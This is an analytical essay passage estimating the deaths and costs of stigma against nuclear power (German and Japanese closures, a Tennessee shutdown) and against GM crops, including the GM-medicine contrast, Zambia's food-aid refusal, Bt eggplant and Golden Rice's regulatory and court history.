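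A rough estimate needs only a death rate for each source of electricity. Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* gives deaths per terawatt-hour, which is about as much electricity as 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year. The rates include air pollution and accidents, from mining the fuel to running the plant, but not climate change. A large reactor with a capacity of one gigawatt produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year and causes 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour, or one death every four years. The number of deaths after it closes depends almost entirely on what replaces it:

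| Replacement for 8 terawatt-hours | Deaths per terawatt-hour | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 | 197 |
| Half coal, half wind | 12.3 | 99 |
| Gas | 2.8 | 23 |
| Wind | 0.04 | 0.3 |

If coal replaces all the lost nuclear power, carbon dioxide emissions also rise by about 8 million tonnes a year. At $50 of damage per tonne, that adds $400 million a year.

The death rates for coal and gas are old and uncertain. Our World in Data's *Death rates from energy production per TWh* (2026) takes them from a 2007 study of European power stations. The true rates could be anywhere from about a quarter of that study's figures to four times as high, so the 197 deaths could be anywhere from about 50 to nearly 800. Our World in Data suspects that the worldwide rates are four to nine times higher than the European ones, because many countries have dirtier plants closer to cities and newer research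 finds air pollution more harmful. The true rate may be lower where coal plants have good filters.

The nuclear figure counts 433 deaths from Chernobyl and 2,314 from Fukushima. Some critics put the Chernobyl toll much higher, but coal would still be deadlier by their estimates. Nuclear accidents would have to have killed about 2.4 million people since 1965 for nuclear power to match coal's death rate per terawatt-hour.

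### Germany after Fukushima

Germany shut eight of its 17 reactors within months of the Fukushima accident and two more by the end of 2017. To estimate how the closures affected the rest of the grid, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, trained a machine-learning model on hourly data about demand, weather, fuel prices and the output of each power plant. The model predicted each plant's output with and without the closures. In tests on data not used in training, it explained 93 percent of the variation in plants' yearly output.

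According to this model, the closures removed 53 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal replaced 28.5 of them, imports 10.2 and gas 8.3, and most of the rest came from lignite, a dirtier kind of coal. The extra pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. Applying the rates in the table above gives about 880 deaths, which is close given how rough those rates are.

Jarvis and colleagues valued each life at $7.9 million, so the deaths cost $8.7 billion a year. Climate damage added $1.8 billion and more expensive generation added $1.6 billion. Including some smaller items, the total was $12.2 billion a year.

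These figures come from a draft, and the published estimate is lower. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) put the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths. A second method in the draft, based on readings from pollution monitors near the plants, had already suggested that the death count might be too high. It gave mortality costs of $4.3 billion, or about 540 deaths, but it counted only people living within 20 kilometres of a plant, so it probably missed some deaths. "Several hundred a year" is a safer summary than 1,100.

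The effect of closing reactors should be measured against what would have happened if they had stayed open. Many defenders of the closures correctly point out that wind and solar power grew by more than nuclear power shrank, and that coal output hardly rose, but these facts only compare output before and after the closures. Suppose a country gets 25 terawatt-hours a year from reactors and 50 from coal, then builds enough wind farms to produce another 25 and closes the reactors. Coal output stays at 50. If the country had kept the reactors, the wind farms could have halved its coal output and, at the rate in the table, prevented about 600 deaths a year.

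This answer fails if Germany built the wind farms because it was closing the reactors. After deciding to close them, the government raised its 2020 target for renewable electricity from 30 to 35 percent. Jarvis and colleagues tested the possibility by assuming that, without the closures, renewables would have produced 30 terawatt-hours less by 2017. That lowered the cost estimate in their draft from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion a year. Deschenes (2022) reports in *Out of phase* that in the published version, which uses data up to 2019, coal and imports still replaced most of the lost power after allowing for faster growth in renewables.

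The harm to the climate is less certain. German power stations need permits under a European cap on carbon emissions, so when they burn more coal, other companies may have to emit less. The cap does not protect people who breathe the smoke from that coal.

### Accidents, waste and repairs

Jarvis and colleagues also counted the savings from avoiding accidents and waste, which opponents of nuclear power often complain such studies leave out. They valued these savings at $3 per megawatt-hour, in line with earlier research, or $0.2 billion a year. Even at ten times that price, the savings came to only $2 billion a year.

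These averages may be misleading for a disaster that is very unlikely but ruinous. Jarvis and colleagues therefore calculated how likely an accident would have to be for the benefits of the closures to match their costs. They assumed that the reactors would otherwise have run about ten years longer, and that an accident would cost $750 billion, the top of the range for Fukushima. The chance of such an accident in Germany over 21 years would have to be about one in three. With the lower costs in the published version, the same calculation gives between one in ten and one in four.

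The real chance was probably much smaller. One estimate gives the world's reactors a 50 percent chance of an accident at least as bad as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4 percent of those reactors, so its share of that risk over 21 years comes to a chance of about 1 percent at most. A German meltdown might cost more than Fukushima, where the wind blew much of the radioactive material out to sea. But even using the lowest published estimate of what the closures cost, a meltdown would have to cost roughly ten times as much as Fukushima for them to break even.

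Old reactors also need repairs. Extending the lives of all 17 would have cost about €500 million each, or €8.5 billion in total, according to a 2012 estimate that Jarvis and colleagues use. That is a large sum, but it would have been paid once, while the closures cost at least €3 billion every year. Replacing the reactors also required extra fossil-fuel plants, which Jarvis and colleagues estimate cost between $8 billion and $28 billion. The average repair cost is a poor guide to any one plant, because a cracked pressure vessel or a worn-out steam generator could cost so much to fix that closure would be justified.

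A later preprint, *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, uses hourly generation data to cover all 17 closures, the last of which was in April 2023. It too finds that the closures led to avoidable carbon emissions. German coal output fell sharply in 2023, helped by imports, weak demand and more wind and solar power. As coal output continues to fall, each lost terawatt-hour of nuclear electricity causes fewer deaths.

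Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled the closure of every American reactor and predicted 5,200 extra pollution deaths in a year, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear phase-out would increase pollution deaths, says study*. American reactors produce about 800 terawatt-hours a year, so that is 6 to 7 deaths per terawatt-hour. This is far below the rate for coal because gas would replace much of the nuclear power. With the renewables that the researchers expected by 2030, the predicted toll fell to about 260.

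### Cold homes in Japan

Closures can also kill by making electricity expensive. After the Fukushima accident, Japan's other reactors stopped for inspection and did not get permission to restart. Utilities burned more imported gas, oil and coal, and bills rose, especially in regions that had relied heavily on nuclear power. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) used these regional differences to estimate how much people cut their electricity use and whether more of them died in very cold weather.

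They attributed about 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 to higher electricity prices in 21 cities that held 28 percent of the population. They concluded that the shutdown had killed more people than the accident, for which they used a toll of 1,232, nearly all from the evacuation rather than radiation. Our World in Data's newer figure for the accident is 2,314, which is higher than the toll from prices in those cities, though a count of cold-weather deaths in the whole country might reverse the comparison again. The claim no longer appears in the abstract of a later version of the paper.

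The estimate leaves out deaths from the smoke of the extra fossil fuel, so it covers only part of the harm. But the deaths it counts were avoidable even with the reactors closed, because the government could have paid the heating bills of poor and elderly people.

### Smaller babies in Tennessee

In 1985 the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a US government power company, stopped all five of its working reactors, at the Browns Ferry and Sequoyah plants. A drought had left its dams short of water, and coal plants replaced the lost nuclear power almost one for one. Severnini (2014), in *Nuclear Shutdown, Coal Power Generation, and Infant Health*, compared babies born in the 18 months before and after the shutdown. He sorted counties by how much more electricity their coal plants produced. The control group was the counties where coal output hardly changed.

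Where the air was already dirtiest, soot and dust rose from between 40 and 50 micrograms per cubic metre to more than 50, and babies were about 134 grams lighter on average. Where pollution rose by a similar amount but stayed below 50, he found no significant effect. Eagle News' *Surge in coal pollution led to smaller newborns* gives the same figure for the version published in 2017. The threshold is less certain than the harm because it comes from comparing a few groups of counties that may have differed in other ways.

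Much of the shutdown had nothing to do with stigma, although people sometimes cite this study as evidence of the harm done by nuclear fear. Severnini reports that inspectors had found 652 violations at Browns Ferry in four years, and that instruments measuring the water level in one of its reactors had malfunctioned. At Sequoyah, a contractor concluded that operators might be unable to shut the reactors down safely in an accident. Regulators did watch nuclear plants more closely than coal plants after Three Mile Island. The better criticism is that nobody was protecting the babies downwind of the coal plants, whose pollution was within the legal limit of 75 micrograms.

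### How much of this was stigma?

Germany is a much clearer case than Tennessee. Its government had decided to extend the lives of its reactors only months before the Fukushima accident, which changed neither their condition nor their economics. *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, notes that the government made no cost-benefit assessment but expected the public to welcome the closures. In a 2015 survey, 81 percent of Germans supported them.

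German reactors carried the hazard that people feared, unlike the shoes and patches in the invented glue example. The stigma was overbroad only if the reactors did more good than harm, and by the figures above, they clearly did. A voter who gave great weight to a very small chance of catastrophe, or who had lost faith in regulators everywhere, could still reasonably support the closures. Those reasons might justify closing a few of the oldest reactors, but they hardly justify closing the newest ones while coal plants kept running.

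Stigma wasn't the only reason for that order of closure. Germany could have shut coal plants first, but it protected them, partly to save mining jobs. Jarvis and colleagues also suspect that voters didn't know how many people coal smoke kills. But without the fear of reactors, Germany wouldn't have closed its nuclear plants, so it seems fair to attribute most of the resulting harm to stigma. That amounts to several hundred deaths and a few billion euros a year in the 2010s.

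The share is smaller for Japan. Regulators had just failed to prevent a disaster, and it made sense to stop similar plants until somebody had checked their defences against earthquakes and floods. That reason justifies the first months of closure much better than the years most reactors then stood idle.

### Plants that nobody built

The largest number in this debate is an estimate of how many deaths operating reactors prevented. In *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, Kharecha and Hansen (2013) put it at 1.84 million between 1971 and 2009, including 117,000 in Germany. They multiplied each country's nuclear output by the death rates for the fuels that would have replaced it, then subtracted 4,900 deaths caused by nuclear power itself. Their death rates come from the same 2007 study that Our World in Data uses, with the same fourfold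 uncertainty either way, so the German figure could be anywhere from 29,000 to 470,000.

Kharecha and Hansen assumed that without nuclear plants, coal would have supplied about 95 percent of the missing power and gas the rest. Sovacool, Parenteau and colleagues (2013) objected in a comment that renewables and energy efficiency can cut emissions faster than reactors, and that Kharecha and Hansen's paper neglected accident costs, waste and the spread of weapons. Kharecha and Hansen answered in a *Response to Comment* that wind and solar output varies with the weather and so can't directly replace a plant that runs all the time. They added that France had raised the nuclear share of its electricity from 8.5 percent to over 70 percent in ten years.

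For past decades, Kharecha and Hansen have the stronger argument about renewables. Even in the 2000s, sources such as wind and solar supplied only about 2 percent of the world's electricity, so they could not have replaced reactors in 1980. But people might have used less electricity or burned more gas, and either would reduce the total number of deaths that nuclear power prevented. The objection is much stronger for the future. Kharecha and Hansen projected that nuclear power would prevent between 420,000 and 7 million more deaths from 2010 to 2050, but they assumed that only fossil fuels could replace it, and they call these figures upper limits.

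None of this measures the harm from not building new reactors, although advocates of nuclear power sometimes use it that way. A rough estimate of that harm for the United States shrinks quickly as the assumptions change. Utilities have cancelled roughly 100 reactors since the early 1970s, dozens of them before Three Mile Island. If each had produced 6 terawatt-hours a year in place of coal, they would have prevented about 15,000 deaths a year. But growth in demand had slowed. If the country needed only half of the reactors, and they would have replaced coal two thirds of the time and gas otherwise, the figure falls to about 5,200. If fear accounts for half of the cancellations, stigma caused about 2,600 of those deaths a year.

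Every fraction in that calculation is a guess. The death rate comes from European coal plants, and American ones of the 1980s may have been several times deadlier. Cancelling a reactor, unlike closing a finished one, saves the money to build it. At the highest American prices, a one-gigawatt reactor cost about $11 billion. A utility could have spent much less than that on filters and scrubbers for several coal plants and prevented many of the same deaths.

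## Why were GM crops opposed when GM medicines were accepted?

Nuclear reactors can melt down, so fear of them at least concerns a real hazard. Any hazard from GM crops is much less clear, and most people accepted medicines made with the same technique.

A gene holds the instructions for making a protein, and the cells of nearly all species follow those instructions the same way, so a gene from one species often works in another. In 1978 scientists put the gene for human insulin into bacteria, which produced the hormone in tanks. Until then, diabetics had injected insulin from pigs and cattle. GM microbes also make chymosin, an enzyme that curdles milk and that cheesemakers used to take from calves' stomachs. The Independent's *The history of GM foods* dates the first British sales of a vegetarian cheese made this way to 1992.

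To make a GM crop, scientists insert a gene into a plant cell and grow a whole plant from it. Bt crops have a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*, and the protein it produces kills certain insects that eat the plant. Other GM crops survive a weedkiller, so a farmer can spray the whole field and kill only the weeds. There is some reason to treat crops more strictly than insulin, because crops grow outdoors, where their pollen can spread. The modified bacteria that make insulin stay in a tank, and the manufacturer purifies the drug.

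Gaskell (2000), in *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union*, reported a 1999 survey of 16,082 people. He counted as opponents those who called a use of biotechnology useless, risky and morally unacceptable, and did not want to encourage it:

| Use | Opponents, 1996 | Opponents, 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic testing | 7% | 8% |
| GM medicines | 9% | 13% |
| GM crops | 21% | 34% |
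| GM food | 39% | 53% |

These percentages exclude people who skipped a question or whose answers fitted none of the three common patterns. Opponents of GM food made up only 24 percent of the whole 1999 sample.

GM medicines did meet resistance in Germany. In the 1980s, campaigners warned that drug-making bacteria might escape, and some compared genetic engineering to Nazi eugenics. The Green Party joined the state government of Hesse in 1985 and then held up permits for a drug factory that the chemical company Hoechst wanted to build, according to Kellogg Insight's *The Fall of German Biotech* (2011). In 1989 a court stopped construction of Hoechst's insulin plant because parliament had not yet authorised the technology, according to the Los Angeles Times' *W. German Gene Plant Blocked*. But the campaigners mainly opposed factories and laboratories, and by 1999 Gaskell found favourable views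 of GM medicines in every EU country.

### How Europe turned against GM food

The first GM food labelled as such in British supermarkets, a tomato paste, went on sale in 1996 and at first outsold the ordinary kind by two to one. In *The 'Great GM Food Debate'*, a study for the British parliament, Durant and Lindsey (2000) identify two events that year as the turning point. In March the government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease, and the news badly damaged trust in food regulators. In the autumn, American soya arrived with GM and ordinary beans mixed together. Shoppers had been able to choose whether to buy the tomato paste, but soya is in so many processed foods that they could no longer choose whether to eat GM ingredients.

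Alarm peaked in February 1999, when about 20 scientists publicly supported Arpad Pusztai, a researcher who had said on television that GM potatoes harmed rats. He had not published his data, and the Royal Society, Britain's academy of science, later judged the experiments flawed. GM food led the national news for more than a week. In January 1999, a quarter of newspaper articles on GM food had also mentioned BSE or a related subject. Political correspondents wrote far more of the news stories than science reporters, who never wrote more than 15 percent of them.

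Iceland, a frozen-food chain, had already removed GM ingredients from its own-brand products in 1998. Other supermarkets followed, and Gaskell thinks they did so mostly to keep up with competitors. Shoppers took the withdrawals as proof of danger. People in his focus groups said they had been eating unsafe food for years without being told.

The EU approved no new GM products after 1998, and in June 1999 five governments declared that they would block approvals until there were rules for labelling and tracing GM ingredients. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. The EU denied that it had a moratorium, but the WTO panel found that one had existed from June 1999 to August 2003 and that 24 of the 27 disputed products had been unduly delayed (WTO, 2006). It also found that national bans on products the EU had already approved lacked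 proper risk assessments.

The ruling doesn't prove that GM crops are safe. The panel examined neither the safety of the products nor the EU's right to require approval before sale, according to *From 800 pages to 1* (2006), a summary of the interim decision. The moratorium had already ended in May 2004, when the EU approved a GM sweetcorn.

### Benefits, companies and nature

Insulin keeps diabetics alive, while the first major GM crops mostly helped farmers and seed companies. Across seven applications of biotechnology, Gaskell found that people judged those they thought less useful to be riskier and less acceptable. The affect heuristic may explain some of this pattern, since disliking a technology can lower people's view of its benefits. The tomato paste is better evidence that benefits matter, because people spent money on it and got more paste for the same price. But a lack of benefits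 can't explain why opposition grew between 1996 and 1999, because GM food didn't become less useful in that time. BSE, the soya shipments and the campaigns are more likely causes.

The contrast between food and medicine has lasted. In a 2025 survey described in Seed World's *New Report Highlights Trust Gap in Agricultural Innovation*, more than 13,000 people in 13 countries were less enthusiastic about new farm technologies than about new health technologies. The survey comes from an industry-backed report co-produced by an arm of Bayer, which sells GM seed.

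Many campaigners distrusted Monsanto, the American company behind the weedkiller-tolerant soya, and objected to its patents on seeds. This can explain only part of the contrast, because drug companies patented GM medicines too, and German drug companies had a poor reputation after the thalidomide scandal. Campaigners have also opposed Golden Rice and other crops from public and non-profit institutions.

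The sense that GM food is unnatural may explain some of the opposition, but it probably doesn't explain why medicines were treated differently. In Gaskell's survey, 92 percent of opponents agreed that GM food was fundamentally unnatural even if it had benefits, but so did 57 percent of supporters. Bacteria given a human gene to make insulin aren't natural either. A large, visible benefit such as insulin can outweigh unease about unnaturalness.

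### Are opponents open to evidence?

Some opponents may not be weighing benefits at all. *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* (Scott, Inbar and Rozin, 2016) surveyed Americans about genetically engineering plants and animals. Of 803 people who gave consistent answers, 64 percent were opposed, and 71 percent of those opponents agreed that it should be prohibited "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". By that standard, nearly half of the 803 treated genetic engineering as a taboo.

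The participants also imagined people eating GM tomatoes, apples, tuna and milk, and rated their own disgust from 1 to 9. The absolutists averaged 5.5, other opponents 4.4 and supporters 2.6. In a separate pilot study, 35 percent of people who answered before reading arguments for GM food were absolutists, compared with 29 percent of those who read the arguments first. This difference could be due to chance.

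In *No Absolutism Here*, Gray and Schein (2016) replied that people are bad at predicting what they would think in a hypothetical world. Most people would also say that child prostitution should be illegal whatever its benefits, but they say so because it harms children. Gray and Schein reanalysed the data and calculated that perceived risk explained 24 times as much of the variation in support for restrictions as disgust did. That ratio is too high, because people who feel disgust also tend to see more risk, and the calculation credits nearly all of the overlap to risk. When the overlap is divided between the two, perceived risk is still clearly the better predictor, explaining 30 percent of the variation compared with 8 percent for disgust.

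A more serious problem is that many participants may have misunderstood the question. *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?* reports five studies in which absolutism fell to almost zero when researchers clarified the question and excluded people who could not validly answer it. After the researchers helped them imagine a world where GM food was safe and useful, most opponents said they would welcome it there.

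*Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2025) has since found that 81 percent of opponents in the United States, 87 percent in Germany and 93 percent in France gave absolutist answers. These opponents were also more willing to engage in activism. Their answers therefore indicate strong feeling, but are weak evidence that nothing could change their minds.

Absolutism also does little to explain why GM medicines met less opposition. Only 6 percent of Gaskell's whole sample opposed them, so at most a quarter of those who opposed GM food can have opposed the medicines too. The rest were not following a rule against moving genes between species.

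### Safety and the critics' other objections

The American Association for the Advancement of Science, quoted by Scott and colleagues, says that eating approved GM crops is no riskier than eating conventional ones, and that every respected body to examine the evidence agrees. In a 2015 Pew Research Center survey, 88 percent of the association's members thought GM food was safe to eat, compared with 37 percent of the American public. This consensus covers the crops that regulators have assessed, and a new crop could still be harmful. In the 1990s a seed company abandoned a soybean with a Brazil nut gene after tests showed it could trigger nut allergies.

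Critics have stronger arguments about farming than about food safety. A farmer whose crop tolerates a weedkiller can spray it all season, which gives resistant weeds a great advantage. If one weed in a million is resistant, and each year of spraying multiplies resistant weeds tenfold relative to the others, half of the weeds will be resistant after six years. Something like this happened with glyphosate, the weedkiller that most of these crops tolerate. Many American farmers responded by spraying more of it or adding older chemicals, and seed companies began selling crops that tolerate those as well. Insects have also evolved resistance to some Bt crops.

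Patents raise a different concern. Farmers who buy patented seed are usually not allowed to save part of the harvest to plant the next year, and a few companies control much of the market. A commentator in the newspaper Dawn saw no compelling evidence that GM food was less healthy than other food, and would have eaten it rather than starve. But he or she feared that patents would let companies "place a padlock on the food chain".

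These are good reasons to regulate weedkillers and limit corporate power, but weaker reasons to reject genetic modification itself, because breeders have also produced weedkiller-tolerant crops without it and companies patent some conventional plants. They hardly apply to an insect-resistant vegetable whose seed farmers can save.

### Zambia's refusal of food aid

In 2002 drought and floods left more than 14 million people in southern Africa short of food, including 2.9 million in Zambia. The United States supplied about half of the region's food aid, and its maize included GM grain. *Feeding the famine* (Zerbe, 2004) recounts that Malawi, Mozambique and Zimbabwe asked for the maize to be milled so that farmers couldn't plant it. Zambia, whose president had called the grain "poison", sent scientists abroad to investigate and then refused even milled maize.

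The scientists thought questions about toxicity and allergies were unresolved. They also feared that GM maize would mix with local varieties and endanger exports to Europe. European opinion seems to have contributed to both worries. One Zambian scientist said that doubts from the British Medical Association were the main reason for the refusal (Coghlan, 2003, *Zambia's GM food fear traced to UK*). According to a University of Pittsburgh lecture summarising the political scientist Robert Paarlberg's account, British supermarkets had warned a Zambian exporter that GM food aid could cost it sales of organic baby corn.

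Milled maize can't grow or cross with local varieties, so the worry about protecting them doesn't explain why Zambia refused it. Either the government believed the food might be unsafe, or it feared European buyers would shun a country with any GM maize in it. The second reason would be a sensible response to the stigma in Europe.

It is hard to say how much harm the refusal did. The World Food Programme, the UN's food aid agency, feared that many people would die, and prepared to move 15,000 tons of GM food from Zambia to Malawi and Zimbabwe, as VOA's *Zambia Wants GM Food Out of Country* (2002) reported. That was about 7 percent of what Zambia needed. Zambian officials insisted that the decision was not killing anyone, and some GM-free maize was already arriving. The United States also deserves some blame, because it refused to mill the grain or give cash instead. Zerbe argues that the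 US sent the maize to promote GM crops and had little interest in the famine. But other donors could not be sure of replacing the food in time, so the Zambian government took a large risk with its citizens' lives.

### Eggplant in India and Bangladesh

The fruit and shoot borer is a caterpillar that tunnels into eggplants, where insecticide can't easily reach it, so farmers in South Asia spray very often. The Indian seed company Mahyco, part-owned by Monsanto, developed a Bt eggplant that kills the borer. India's regulators cleared it in 2009, but in February 2010 the environment minister imposed an indefinite moratorium, citing public opposition, disagreement among scientists and a lack of independent testing. Farmers were already growing Bt cotton on most of India's cotton land, and Indians eat oil from its seeds.

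In 2013, Bangladesh approved local eggplant varieties containing Mahyco's Bt gene. *The Impacts of GM Foods* (Ahmed, Hoddinott and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial that randomly assigned villages to grow either Bt or ordinary eggplant. The Bt crop yielded 3,564 kilograms more per hectare, a 51 percent increase, and farmers growing it spent 37.5 percent less on pesticides.

In an earlier summary, IFPRI, the research institute that designed the trial, reported a yield increase of only 42 percent. It also said that the pesticides' toxicity to the environment fell by 56 percent, and that people in households growing the crop reported 10 percent fewer symptoms of pesticide exposure. The Bangladeshi institute that bred the varieties took part in the evaluation, and the US government's aid agency supported it, so neither was neutral. Random assignment still makes the results on yield and cost fairly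 convincing, but the results on symptoms are less certain because farmers knew which crop they were growing.

Indian farmers might have gained less, since pests and growing conditions vary, and borers may eventually evolve resistance. But India gave up a crop that would probably have reduced its farmers' exposure to insecticide. More independent tests could have answered some of the minister's objections without an indefinite ban.

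### Where farmers grow GM crops now

Farmers in 31 countries grew GM crops in 2024, according to ISAAA (2026), an industry-backed group that released its figures with Bayer and the trade association CropLife. Asia and Oceania had 20.81 million hectares, nearly 10 percent of the total. That implies more than 200 million hectares worldwide, roughly an eighth of all cropland. Most of this land is in the Americas, and nearly all of it grows soya, maize, cotton or rapeseed. The Philippines grew 709,000 hectares of GM maize, much of it for animal feed. The country had also approved Bt eggplant and Golden Rice, but a court halted both in 2024.

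The EU grows very little GM maize, mostly in Spain, but it imports millions of tonnes of GM soya a year to feed its livestock. Shops there don't have to label meat, milk or eggs from animals that ate it. The stigma has therefore done little to stop GM crops that become animal feed, cloth or refined oil. It has been much more effective against GM rice, wheat and vegetables, which people eat directly and poor families depend on most.

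## Did opposition keep Golden Rice from the people it was meant for?

Supporters of GM crops often cite Golden Rice as proof that fear of the technology kills. Its grain contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, and scientists designed it for poor families who eat little except rice. In 2016, 107 Nobel laureates called on Greenpeace to stop campaigning against it and asked whether the campaign was a crime against humanity. According to the Genetic Literacy Project, a website that favours GM crops, Greenpeace answered that nobody was blocking the rice. For most of the crop's history Greenpeace was closer to the truth, because breeders had no variety that farmers would have wanted to grow. But since 2024, a court order won by Greenpeace and its allies has kept the rice out of Philippine fields.

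### Why the first version was too weak

Vitamin A keeps the eyes working and helps the body resist infection. About 190 million children are deficient in it, according to Swamy, Marundan and colleagues (2021) in *Development and characterization of GR2E Golden rice introgression lines*. Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, cite estimates that the deficiency blinds between 250,000 and 500,000 children a year, and that more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. Others die of infections such as measles without going blind.

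Rice plants make beta-carotene in their leaves, but no known variety makes it in the white part of the grain, so breeders could not add the trait by crossing varieties. The grain does contain the raw material, and an enzyme called phytoene synthase can join two molecules of it into a longer chain. A second enzyme turns the chain into lycopene, the red pigment in tomatoes. Other enzymes then close the ends of the lycopene into rings, which makes beta-carotene.

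In the version published in 2000, Ingo Potrykus, Peter Beyer and their colleagues used daffodil genes for the first and last steps and a bacterial gene for the middle one. The grain contained only about 1.7 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram. Researchers later found that rice does the last step, closing the rings, by itself, so two added genes were enough. In 2005 scientists at Syngenta replaced the daffodil gene for the first step with a more active one from maize, and the best plants reached 37 micrograms of carotenoids per gram, most of it beta-carotene.

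Suppose a young child needs 200 micrograms of vitamin A a day, and the body makes one microgram of it from every four micrograms of beta-carotene. If rice were the only source, the child would have to eat about 470 grams of the 2000 version a day, weighed before cooking, far more than a toddler can eat. About 22 grams of the best 2005 rice would be enough.

The plants that breeders later prepared for farmers fall in between. Swamy and colleagues measured roughly 4 to 6 micrograms per gram in Philippine varieties and about 11 in a Bangladeshi one. They estimate that the rice can supply 30 to 50 percent of the average requirement for vitamin A, which would help a deficient child but wouldn't always be enough.

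### From American rice to Asian fields

The International Rice Research Institute (IRRI), a public research centre in the Philippines, received its first Golden Rice seeds in January 2001. They belonged to a type common in the United States, so breeders had to move the new genes into Asian varieties by crossing the two and then repeatedly crossing the offspring with the Asian parent. Each round halves the remaining American DNA on average, so five rounds after the first cross leave about 1.6 percent. Each round also takes at least one growing season, and breeders had to start again with the stronger version of 2005.

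Genetic engineers couldn't choose where in the plant's DNA the new genes would land. They call each successful insertion an "event", and rice institutes received six events of the 2005 version. In 2009 the project picked one called GR2-R. IRRI and the government's Philippine Rice Research Institute (PhilRice) ran field trials of it from 2011 to 2013. In August 2013 about 400 demonstrators destroyed a trial field in the Bicol region. Dubock (2015), in *Golden Rice*, recounts that the demonstrators also abused officials and the government promised to prosecute the demonstrators.

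The GR2-R version of Golden Rice yielded less than ordinary rice, and breeders switched to another version, GR2-E. In trials in the Philippines and Bangladesh in 2015 and 2016, GR2-E rice generally yielded about as much as the varieties they had bred it into, although in one Philippine trial it yielded about a fifth less.

Food regulators in Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States judged GR2-E safe in 2018, and the Philippines approved it as food in 2019. In July 2021 the Philippines became the first country to permit growing it commercially, according to The Star's *Philippines approves commercial use of genetically engineered rice* (2021).

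### The Philippine court case

Pilot planting was under way in early 2023 when opponents asked the Philippine Supreme Court for a writ of kalikasan, a legal remedy against threats to the environment. They included Greenpeace and MASIPAG, a network of farmers, scientists and campaign groups. The Supreme Court sent the case to the Court of Appeals, which revoked the permit on 17 April 2024. The appeals court ordered PhilRice to stop growing and testing the rice until the safety and legal questions were settled, the Philippine News Agency reported in *CA issues Writ of Kalikasan vs. Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant*.

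PhilRice had argued that the opponents should have appealed within the Department of Agriculture first. The Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, reported that the court found this expectation unreasonable because the case concerned perceived threats to people's constitutional right to health. In August 2024 the court narrowed its order, which PhilRice says now forbids commercial propagation. PhilRice then asked the Supreme Court to overturn the decision, according to *Lift ban on Golden Rice, High Court urged* (Arcalas, 2024). The Supreme Court was still reviewing the case in December 2025 and appears not to have ruled since.

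Both sides have tried to influence how judges see GM crops. ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) describes a two-day event that ISAAA and the trade association CropLife Philippines held that autumn for members of the judiciary, including representatives of the Supreme Court. Judges need to understand the science, but opponents could fairly object to the industry teaching it to them while a case was apparently still pending.

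The ruling hasn't stopped regulators from approving other GM rice. On 27 April 2026 they issued a permit for PhilRice's high-iron, high-zinc rice, six months after PhilRice applied (PhilRice, 2026). It carries genes from rice and from a wild Asian apple, and its developers hope it will reduce anaemia and stunted growth. They still have to register it as a variety and test whether it improves nutrition. MASIPAG has objected to this rice too, warning of risks to health, biodiversity and farmers' livelihoods, according to Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026).

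### Where the 1.4 million life-years come from

In the best-known estimate of the harm from delay, Wesseler and Zilberman calculated that India lost at least 1.4 million life-years because it didn't introduce Golden Rice between 2002 and 2012. These are disability-adjusted life-years, which combine years lost to early death with years of illness, weighted by severity. The figure is therefore much higher than the number of deaths.

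They started from earlier research, which found that vitamin A deficiency costs India about 2.3 million life-years every year and kills about 71,600 children. In that research's pessimistic scenario, Golden Rice would save about 204,000 life-years a year once enough farmers had adopted it, or 9 percent of the total. Wesseler and Zilberman added up the benefits of all future years, counting each year's benefits 3 percent less than those of the year before. If the rice had arrived in 2002, the total, B, would have been 5.567 million life-years. If the same benefits start ten years later, each is worth less by a factor of 1.03¹⁰, so the loss is

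L = B(1 − 1/1.03¹⁰) = 5.567 million × 0.256 ≈ 1.42 million.

The result depends most on the starting date. In 2002 the stronger version of the rice didn't exist. If India could have had usable seed only from 2009, the loss by 2012 falls to about 380,000 life-years. If it couldn't have had any until 2012, the loss is zero.

B could also be much too low or too high. In the optimistic scenario, Wesseler and Zilberman's financial estimates rise nearly sevenfold, and if life-years rose similarly, the loss would be close to 10 million life-years. But three quarters of the benefits come from preventing deaths and permanent damage in young children, and trials disagree about how many deaths vitamin A prevents. Adrian Dubock, who managed the Golden Rice project, cites trials in which a source of vitamin A prevented 23 to 34 percent of deaths among children under five. A later trial of vitamin A capsules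 among about a million children in northern India, published in 2013, found about 4 percent fewer deaths, a difference that could be due to chance. Critics doubted that all the children had received their doses. If the true effect in India is nearer to 4 percent, B may be several times too large.

Wesseler and Zilberman also calculated how large a feared cost would have to be to justify delaying Golden Rice. They assumed that a government would approve the rice at once unless it saw some extra cost, such as environmental damage or angry voters. They valued a life-year at $500 and gave the feared cost a 50 percent chance of proving unfounded, with an answer expected in ten years. Under these assumptions, the cost had to be at least $1.7 billion, or $199 million a year over the decade, which they call an indicator of the opposition's economic power.

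That conclusion is circular because they inferred the feared cost from the delay and didn't measure anyone's influence on the government. If India had no suitable seed to approve, that alone would explain the delay.

The model is more useful for explaining the timing of protests. A short wait costs little, so a government that expects an answer soon will delay approval over a smaller worry. In the model's formula, a dollar of feared cost counts as $1.63 if the government expects to wait ten years and $1.97 if it expects to wait six months. Opponents therefore gain most by raising new doubts just before a decision.

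### Was there anything to approve?

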